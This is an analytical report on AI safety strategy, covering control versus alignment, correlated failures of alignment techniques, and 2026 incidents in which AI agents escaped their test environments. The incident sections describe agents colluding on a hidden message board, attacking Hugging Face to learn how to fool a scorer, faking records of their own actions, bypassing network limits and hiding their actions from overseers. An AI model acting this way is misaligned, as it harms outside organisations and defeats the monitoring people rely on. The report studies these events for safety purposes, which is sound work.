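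Advocates of control also consider their work tractable. They say developers need no fundamental breakthrough to meet the control standard for early systems, whereas Wentworth himself says nobody knows how to align superintelligence. In the toy model, a billion dollars improves the odds by a similar amount at either stage. Control would become the better investment if money spent on alignment achieved less than an eighteenth of the assumed improvement. That is a wide margin, but spending on a problem nobody knows how to solve could easily fall that far short.

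The toy model also treats the stages as independent, although the first is supposed to help with the second. For Shlegeris, control includes getting useful research from an AI that would rather sabotage it. If control halved the first risk and also made early systems useful enough to raise the chance of success at the second stage from 1% to 1.9%, it would do as much good as the spending on alignment.

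Control might also give researchers more time to work on alignment by preventing early systems from causing a disaster. Researchers could use those systems to gather evidence that might persuade developers to slow down. Critics answer that developers would use well-controlled AI to build superintelligence sooner, too. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, though he did not say the objection was wrong. The extra time is probably much more valuable if developers or governments also limit how fast stronger systems are built.

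A comment on *Anti-Slop Interventions* raises a different objection to Wentworth's story. If an AI's safety research sounds good but doesn't work, its ideas for improving itself should have the same fault, so it would not quickly lead to superintelligence. One answer is that capability improvements are easier to check. A developer can see whether a new model scores higher on a test, but has no similar test for whether a superintelligence would be safe.

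About eight months after the first exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but had not argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Until there is better evidence on that point, funding both to some degree seems more justified than dropping either. Control needs enough money to make early systems usable, but the toy model gives a good reason not to give it most of the research effort.

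### Alignment techniques that fail together

The effort spent on prevention may also provide less protection than it seems to. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether different ways of aligning a model would fail under the same conditions. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they always coincided. If 1% of one technique's failures had a cause that also defeated the other nine, all ten would fail about once in 1,000 cases, ten million times as often as if their failures were independent.

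Dung and Mai judged seven techniques against seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling to accept the cost or loss of performance
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave more widely
- checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
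- what a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

Their table gives these results:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
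| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the model linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a task among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the result | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, with 2 unclear |

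(The text suggests that iterated amplification may also be open to deception and collusion, which would raise its count to 4.)

The three cheapest techniques, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share five of the seven failure conditions, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than if they failed independently. Scientist AI and iterated amplification fail under fewer conditions, but they cost more or perform worse, so a company competing with others has little reason to choose them. Dung and Mai suggest that governments could fund work on them.

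Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair. Debate may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering avoids most of the problems that affect debate. Both fail together only under dangerous generalisation, which causes six of the seven techniques to fail. But the paper reports no known case of a highly capable general system trained by debate, so this pair was still mostly a research proposal.

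These are Dung and Mai's judgements, not measured failure rates, and they call their analysis exploratory. The table shows which techniques could fail under the same condition, but not how likely each condition is. They also cite some experimental evidence of shared failure, from a study in which researchers planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. Several standard training methods together failed to remove the trigger.

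Dung and Mai analyze only training and design techniques, but they consider monitoring and other external safeguards promising additions because they are so different from these. This is a good argument for putting some effort into fallbacks, even if each one is less reliable than another training method. The advantage shrinks if the monitor is an AI model that the company trained in the same way, because the two models could collude or share a blind spot. Simple limits on what a model can access do not have this weakness.

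### Whether postponing failure makes it worse

In *AI Safety* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question whether safety work helps at all. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Refusing would be kinder, because she would then fall from a lower height and break an ankle instead of her neck.

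Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. As one possible definition, they suggest an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of that first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

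It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The paper presents this as a puzzle that readers can resolve only by saying which premise they reject. The argument does not apply to sterile surgical instruments, because sterilising a scalpel does not lead to more dangerous scalpels. It fits the *Eastland* better, since the ship's new lifeboats raised its passenger limit.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, that failure is certain. Suppose the harm from a failure doubles every year and a safety measure delays the first failure by three years. If failure is certain either way, the measure makes the harm eight times as great. But if the measure also has a more than seven-in-eight chance of preventing the failure altogether, it reduces the expected harm. The argument can therefore hold if there is some doubt that failure is certain, but not if there is strong evidence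 that safety measures work.

Cappelen and colleagues call the belief that safety can improve faster than danger "optimism", and give three reasons to doubt it. First, every safeguard ultimately depends on fallible people and devices. Second, near-perfect safety gets harder to improve, whereas doing damage requires no precision. Third, even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, chance would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later this happened, the worse the results would be. In a separate reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their doubt that anyone will align very powerful AI.

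Another answer is to prepare fallbacks, so that a more powerful system does not necessarily do more harm. The philosophers do not object to ordinary fallbacks, but they doubt that fallbacks can prevent the worst outcomes, a task they compare to removing a ripple from a pond after someone has thrown a stone. They also warn that a fallback may delay the first failure. They make an exception for measures that both help prevent a failure and limit its harm. For example, handles fixed to a rock face make a climber less likely to fall and give a falling climber something to grab. Access limits on an AI model may do both if they stop small errors and restrict the damage from large ones.

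A stronger objection, which the paper itself discusses, is that the argument covers only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall by 2,000. The paper answers that later AI disasters are not certain in the same way, and that an early one might lead people to prevent the next. Some critics of control similarly worry that preventing small accidents will also prevent the alarm that could make people act.

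That answer depends on people learning the right lesson from a small disaster, and other industries have a mixed record of doing so. The sinking of the *Titanic* led to better bulkheads as well as more lifeboats, but gas eruptions on two other Transocean rigs did not prevent the Macondo blowout. Allowing a disaster in order to learn from it would also be sure to cause harm, and the benefit is uncertain. Developers can learn from near misses and test failures, which do far less harm, if they report them.

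The argument also depends on AI becoming steadily more powerful. In an online discussion of *AI Safety*, a commenter who had skimmed the paper objected that the main safety measure on offer is to pause development. A pause would stop AI's growth in power instead of helping it continue, so the third premise would not apply to it. *AI Safety* itself mentions a ban on certain kinds of research as a possible consequence of its argument. The argument is therefore most convincing against safety work that mainly lets developers build stronger systems sooner, and much less convincing against limits on what they build.

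### Whether alignment can be solved at all

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) criticises the hope that developers could solve alignment once and then build freely. It argues that people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself, so developers have no fixed target to align models with. Even with a fixed target, nobody can generally guarantee that a model will meet it in every situation. Models that each behave well could also still cause harm together. In one experiment the paper cites, organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics.

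The case against guarantees is partly mathematical. For some broad classes of system, no general procedure can decide whether a program will always meet a requirement. These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that developers may solve narrow problems under restricted conditions. This gives weight to the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough. Großmann agrees that it often is, but points out that rare failures add up. A model that failed dangerously once in 10 million tasks and carried out a billion tasks a day would have 100 dangerous failures daily.

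The limits of training do not justify moving all the effort to monitoring, which has similar limits. No general method can recognise every harmful action in advance, and in some experiments monitors became less reliable when agents had information about them. Both training and monitoring can still reduce the risk. The builders of ships, reactors and rockets also had no proof of safety and worked with estimates of the remaining risk.

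Großmann still sees value in alignment research, but wants more resources now for tracking how AI affects society and making institutions more resilient. For example, if AI agents flooded a public office with applications, developers and officials should be ready to respond together. Such a fallback would help even if the developer's training and monitoring had both failed, but a developer cannot build it alone.

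## AI agents that acted outside their test environments in 2026

The developers' plans mostly describe what a company would do if a model misbehaved, and in 2026 several models did. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during security tests, and an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training. Each case raises the question of why the agents did things nobody had authorised (the primary hazard) and, separately, why the isolation or monitoring around them (the fallback) did not stop them in time.

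### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into practice software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. Some of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, but OpenAI says an internal research model of similar size was mainly responsible for what followed. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full cyber risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that the company had not told the models to target Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

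The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a shared message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in five days. On 11 July about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, and they got as far as running their own code on its servers. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway, partly because they expected it to help the other agents.

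Several parts of OpenAI's fallback failed. The agents got past the isolation between them and then the barrier to the internet, and OpenAI did not notice in time. Hugging Face's own fallback ended the break-in by catching and containing the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

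OpenAI had earlier warning signs. According to its technical report, agents used a shared internal service to communicate in unexpected ways in May, and in early July agents compromised that service and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring".

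OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company later tested the safeguards it used for released models at the time, and believes they would have prevented the attack. If that is right, OpenAI had a working fallback but had reduced it for the test. METR's inquiry did not cover the safeguards, so the claim depends on OpenAI's account alone. The incident also points to a general problem with testing dangerous abilities. Developers reduce the safeguards to see what a model can do, and they do so on hacking tasks, which are unusually likely to make agents probe their surroundings. The fallback is then weakest when the central event is most likely, so f × q greatly underestimates the risk.

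### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information on how the automatic scorer worked.

Many of the agents had been stuck from the start because some ExploitGym tasks were impossible. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag without solving the task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. About 700 agents therefore attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find material that would show them how the scorer judged solutions, so that they could make a false one look real. As METR understands it, OpenAI never checked the record of the agents' work, and the flag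 alone would have passed.

The agents' motive affects which preventive measures would help. If their goal had been to get the answers, OpenAI could have removed the temptation by keeping the answers off the internet. An agent whose goal is to fool a scorer can have a reason to misbehave on any automatically scored task, so prevention requires changing its training and giving it tasks it can solve.

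Monitoring was exposed to a common-cause failure, because the motive that leads an agent to break the rules also leads it to damage the evidence. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to fake some entries, though METR saw only small trials. The agents meant to deceive the scorer, not people, but the fake entries would also deceive a human or automatic monitor reading them. The agents did not seem interested in altering their written reasoning, so monitors still had at least one source they could use.

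METR's findings have limits. Its staff relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. The staff could not question the main model, and their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. They also studied only agents that had used the message board, at most about 6% of those launched, so the findings do not show how a typical agent behaved.

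### Anthropic's breaches and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests.

The tests ran in another company's environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, when it needed several. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

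The models' behaviour is harder to judge. They had been told they had no internet access, and in one test the fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model could have attacked that site believing it was following instructions. But Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that one older Claude model carried on after recognising that the system was probably real.

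Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models showed motivated reasoning and recklessness. They may have explained away signs that the internet was real so that they could keep treating it as a simulation, and they seemed willing to do harm to solve a test. Anthropic had not yet established how much the models knew. If they believed the targets were practice systems, the case is closer to what Google DeepMind's plan calls a mistake than to misalignment, and clearer test design would have prevented much of it.

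On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's security tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so isolation had not failed, and only instructions and monitoring could have limited what the model did.

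The Institute also found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left where anyone could find it. According to OpenAI, the agents had no explicit instructions about using the internet, which the Institute considers a possible cause. Clear instructions are a preventive measure that takes little effort, and they would probably have helped in these tests. They would have helped less at Hugging Face, where the agents had already recognized that they were out of bounds.

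### The training run of 20 September

In OpenAI's next incident, an agent in training had to use a set of clues and a stored copy of the web to identify who wrote a blog post. After its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent guessed which public test the task came from and looked for the answer in that test's data, but did not find it. It then found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send 18 questions to a public chatbot, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

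This time the monitoring worked, flagging the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

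The delay of two and a half hours did little harm because the agent was only asking a chatbot for help. A delay that long could have mattered a great deal in July, when the agents went from first gaining access to Hugging Face to running their own code there in less than a day.

OpenAI said that its training already penalised this behaviour correctly, but the agent did it anyway. This shows that developers cannot assume a model still in training has learned what they are trying to teach it, though one case doesn't show how often such a penalty fails.

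### Where the behaviour came from

Anthropic thinks flawed training tasks are a large part of the cause. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. If cheating is one way to pass a task, or the only way, the model may learn to cheat more widely.

To test this, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. It then put the model into simulated incidents, some of them based on the attack on Hugging Face. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons when that satisfied a grader. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

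The experiment is good evidence that flawed tasks can produce this behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much they contributed to the real incidents. Anthropic had deliberately concentrated the flawed tasks, and another AI model simulated the results of every action. The company's released models did comparatively well in the simulations, yet Claude models had broken into three real organisations, so the simulations do not fully predict real behaviour. Anthropic does not consider cheating in training the only cause.

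The company had been working on the problem before July. In February it threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after finding signs of cheating. By spring its teams were producing training tasks faster than they could check them, and in April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Even so, people sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

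### What the companies changed

The main changes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described can be sorted by the central event used here, a model acting against its instructions:

| Change | Company | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| More alignment training, and higher standards for a model to meet | OpenAI | Prevention |
| Repair of training tasks that reward cheating (mostly before July) | Anthropic | Prevention |
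| Test instructions that state what is out of bounds | Anthropic | Prevention |
| Checks that a test can be solved | Anthropic | Prevention |
| Stronger isolation and tighter network limits | Both | Fallback |
| Monitors that stop suspicious actions as they happen | Both | Fallback |
| Attempts by models to escape, under supervision, to find weak points | Both | Fallback (upkeep) |
| Tests that tempt a model to attack the systems around it | OpenAI | Uncertain |
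| Monitors inside training | Both | Uncertain |
| Safety documents before training continues | OpenAI | Uncertain |

Tests that tempt a model to misbehave are an uncertain case because they only measure behaviour, and they prevent harm only if the company holds back or retrains a model that fails. OpenAI built one from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of runs. Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

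A monitor used during training is a fallback if it only stops a run, but it becomes prevention when its alerts also lower the model's score. Anthropic adjusted its training monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evading detection, a risk DeepMind had warned about in its plan.

OpenAI's new rules give staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert about a likely serious breach is false; otherwise, they should pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it covers. OpenAI announced the rule in August, so it already had a suitable deadline on 20 September, but it missed that deadline by about two hours.

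In November the company presented Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a command and does not depend on each research project building its own off switch. The system addresses the part of the fallback that failed in September, but someone still has to decide to give the command.

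OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from November, describes how the company now divides its reliance between the two kinds of measure. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's alignment. It allows no live internet access at this stage. Once a model has wider access, alignment matters more. This order is sensible because isolation becomes less useful when a model needs the internet and company systems to do its work.

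### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any RL training run on their most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks, and other dangerous industries already use them. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new abilities can appear at each stage and make the argument less rigorous than one for an aircraft or a reactor. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

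A safety case supports prevention if it shows that a model won't try to escape, and supports the fallback if it shows that an attempt couldn't succeed.

The run of 20 September already had a safety case of some kind, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but the run continued for hours. A better case would also cover what happens after an alert, with evidence from drills in which staff deliberately trigger the stop. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would put developers far ahead of where they were.

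### The pause as a fallback

A company can also pause its own work. This is a fallback because it comes after something has gone wrong, and it can cover models that have not misbehaved but share the same weaknesses. A pause doesn't fix anything by itself, so its value depends on what the company does during it.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic used to promise not to go ahead with a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It dropped the promise in February 2026, saying it could not make such a commitment alone. According to Security Careers Help, a website relaying a TIME report, Anthropic now promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and thinks the risk of catastrophe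 is significant. It also publishes a roadmap of its goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, which is a serious objection to a long pause. But the new conditions leave a large gap, because a company close behind the leader would have no duty to delay, however high it thought the risk was. Anthropic also decides for itself whether both conditions are met.

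A promise made in advance also takes the decision away from people under pressure. Cirrus pilots learned this when they began deciding before take-off at what point they would use the parachute. Without such a promise, a pause depends on managers being willing to stop when stopping is expensive.

In the event, both companies paused several times in 2026:

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
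| OpenAI | Staff use of a model built for long tasks, after new kinds of failure | Until it had added tests and monitoring (by 20 July) |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside security tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks | Several weeks, longer for some |
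| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models, after 20 September | 11 days |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the earliest of these pauses, which came before the company knew of its part in the Hugging Face attack. The pauses show that a company may stop for a few weeks without having promised to, but they are poor evidence that it would stop for a year while a rival pulled ahead. Fortune (2026) also noted that the two companies, both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. That would make a short pause less of a sacrifice than it appears.

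At least one weakness went unnoticed during the August pauses. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under new security requirements, and 23 days later an agent in training found the gap in the network restrictions. Pausing tests also keeps a company from learning how dangerous its model is.

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. The model was not part of the September training pause. The cancellation was prevention as far as the public was concerned, because nobody outside OpenAI had begun to use the model, but it was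 a fallback within the company because training had already produced a model that overstepped its limits.

Since then both companies have argued for pauses that also bind their competitors. Anthropic had called in August for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and described the decision as unrelated to any incident. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, citing the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason. To cross the first limit, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its models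 reliably, which is a test of the fallback. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the suggested measure of ability is hard to compare between companies.

### Whether the behaviour should have come first

On one reading of these events, the fallback worked, but late. Hugging Face contained the attack, and OpenAI's monitoring, which had missed the agents' message boards for weeks, later raised an alert in 15 minutes. The remaining faults were ordinary ones that engineers know how to fix, such as an open connection or a stop that did not trigger.

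The other reading is that the companies should have dealt with the behaviour before giving such capable agents so much opportunity. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these claims yet. The developers accept part of the argument. Anthropic wrote that containment and monitoring do not address why a model acted as it did, and OpenAI wants future models to be so well aligned that they never set off the monitors. The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives.

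Tests can involve so many agents that it is hard to rely on better behaviour alone. If one agent in 1,000 tries to leave its test environment, a test with 20,000 agents will produce about 20 attempts. Even if better training cuts the rate a hundredfold, there will still be an attempt in about one such test in five. A single success can be enough, because agents share what they find. Of 533 agents active on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% quickly joined in.

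Prevention still matters because, on the same figures, a fallback that faces 20 attempts in every test will eventually fail to stop one. It has a much better chance if it faces only one attempt every five tests. Agents that no longer try to fool a scorer also have less reason to tamper with the records that monitors depend on. The companies were right to repair the isolation first, because they could do it in weeks and the models were still running. But the regression in GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that good behaviour in one version may not carry over to the next, so developers will need to establish it again each time, with the fallback already in place.

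Outsiders may soon be better able to judge OpenAI's alignment and monitoring. In November the company agreed to give four independent organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, is due to assess the two separately on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

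## Emergency plans for loss of control of AI

In the incidents of 2026, the developer or the organisation under attack could still stop the agents. Some researchers want governments to prepare for incidents that no single organisation could stop, and argue that AI safety has neglected this kind of fallback.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for the most serious cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher says discussion of AI safety has focused almost entirely on prevention and alignment.

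Developers already work on isolation and monitoring, but Gruetzemacher counts these as prevention because his central event is the loss of control itself. He complains that very little work covers what to do once these measures have failed too. This had begun to change by the time he wrote, since the research organisations RAND and Apollo Research had both published response plans in 2025.

### From detection to recovery

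Gruetzemacher's plan follows the usual steps for handling a computer security incident:

1. Detection: someone notices that an AI system may be out of control.
2. Verification: experts confirm that the threat is real.
3. Containment: the authorities cut off what the system needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories or electric power.
4. Threat neutralisation: they remove the system, or whatever set it off, before they lift the containment.
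5. Recovery: they restore normal services and use what they have learned to improve the plan.

The fourth step matters because a contained system may start again as soon as its computers and networks come back. The most reliable way to prevent this is to replace the equipment or leave it disconnected, which would be extremely expensive. A RAND researcher has suggested sending a second AI system to hunt down the first. Gruetzemacher points out that the second system would probably need as much freedom as the first, so it could become a new danger.

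The response also depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accident, many AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. The remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic device that disconnects systems quickly and is easy to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and reactors shut down when their readings leave the safe range. If the circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

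In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Officials then take increasingly severe measures, each needing approval from a higher authority, and keep every measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher sorts the measures for both cases into three classes:

| Class | Limits on infrastructure | If a system resists control | If the loss of control is accidental |
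|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools used against it | Automatic off switches, closed environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Cutting networks, denying computing power, joint action by several countries | Shutdown orders from regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing |
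| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

The plan leaves out detection and verification, although much of it depends on them. Gruetzemacher expects the response to work even if both are poor, yet he also says a Class 2 shutdown needs extremely high confidence that the threat is real. Officials would also have to know which kind of incident they faced, and Gruetzemacher accepts that many AI systems interacting by accident could look like a deliberate attack.

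He has not tested the framework in an exercise. He based it on analogies with nuclear strategy, financial markets and computer security, and he says that the boundaries between its classes are vague and that it needs much more work before anyone could use it. His most practical advice is for developers to write their own incident plans, because without major new regulation only they are likely to stop an adversarial incident while Class 0 measures are still enough.

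### When the response does the damage

Shutting down networks or power would create a very large induced hazard. A few days without digital services could break supply chains, and Gruetzemacher thinks a Class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He suggests using each class of measure only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause.

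That rule is too permissive, because the alarm may be false and the shutdown may not work. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, s the chance that a shutdown would stop it, D the damage it would then prevent, and C the damage done by the shutdown. The shutdown is worthwhile only if

p × s × D > C.

If a shutdown would do as much damage as it might prevent, it can't be expected to prevent more damage than it does, even if the threat is real and the shutdown is certain to work. If it would do a tenth of the damage it might prevent, and would work half the time, officials should be more than 20% sure that the threat is real before ordering it.

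Automatic circuit breakers are harder to justify because they can trip by mistake. If one trips falsely once a year and a genuine incident happens once in 50 years, it causes 51 shutdowns for each incident it stops. To be worthwhile, each shutdown must do less than about a fiftieth of the damage that stopping the incident prevents. This is easy to achieve for a single data centre but probably not for a national power grid. Gruetzemacher also considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2.

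He therefore wants society to be better able to withstand the response. Food reserves, medical supplies and backup power would reduce C. In the example above, halving C would lower the required confidence from 20% to 10%, so leaders could act earlier and on weaker evidence. These preparations would also help in a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, so they are worth considering even for people who doubt that AI will ever cause such an emergency.

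A second kind of resilience is meant to keep containment possible however capable AI becomes. For example, robots could have a check built into their hardware that stops them working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their permission. Power stations could have physical off switches that software cannot override, and restarting a station could require two people to be present. Such switches would need strong protection, since a saboteur could use them too.

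Gruetzemacher presents resilience as more politically realistic than slowing AI development. That seems right for food reserves and backup power, but rebuilding the controls of robots and power stations around the world would be a huge project, and he does not know which organisation could run it.

### The coordination gap

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a conference paper, that developers' policies "implicitly assume" prevention will succeed. This is not true of everything developers have written, since Google DeepMind's technical plan includes a second line of defence in case training fails. But the safeguards in these plans mostly operate inside one company, and the plans do not set out what a cloud provider, power company or government should do if a model escapes.

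One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but then fails to make itself more capable. Nobody would know how dangerous it was, and current policies have no clear trigger or procedure for such a case. A milder form of the problem occurred when Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

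Other fields have prepared for their own emergencies. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a set time, before anyone is sure how serious they are. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, so they do not have to agree on terms during a crisis. In the United States, a designated agency brings together the companies in each critical industry.

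Mengesha gives an economic explanation for the gap. Everyone benefits if a company prepares for a crisis, but that company bears most of the cost, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments based on climate change, players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood what was at stake.

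The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of possible crises, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them, including what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or publicly owned computers, and a company that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

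The paper supports this proposal with comparisons and a reading of existing policies, and presents no new data. Mengesha warns that companies could file impressive plans they cannot carry out, and that the authority could mistake them for readiness. Regular exercises would reduce this risk, and even a small registry with a few willing participants could run them.

Mengesha accepts that prevention still deserves priority against threats to humanity's existence, and claims only that additional effort may achieve more if spent on coordination. This is plausible because the first steps, such as agreeing whom to call and what each organisation would do, need few resources, and few organisations seem to have taken them.

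### Planning by capability

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose starting instead with what a government must be able to do. They give the example of Britain, where influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but pandemic plans did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

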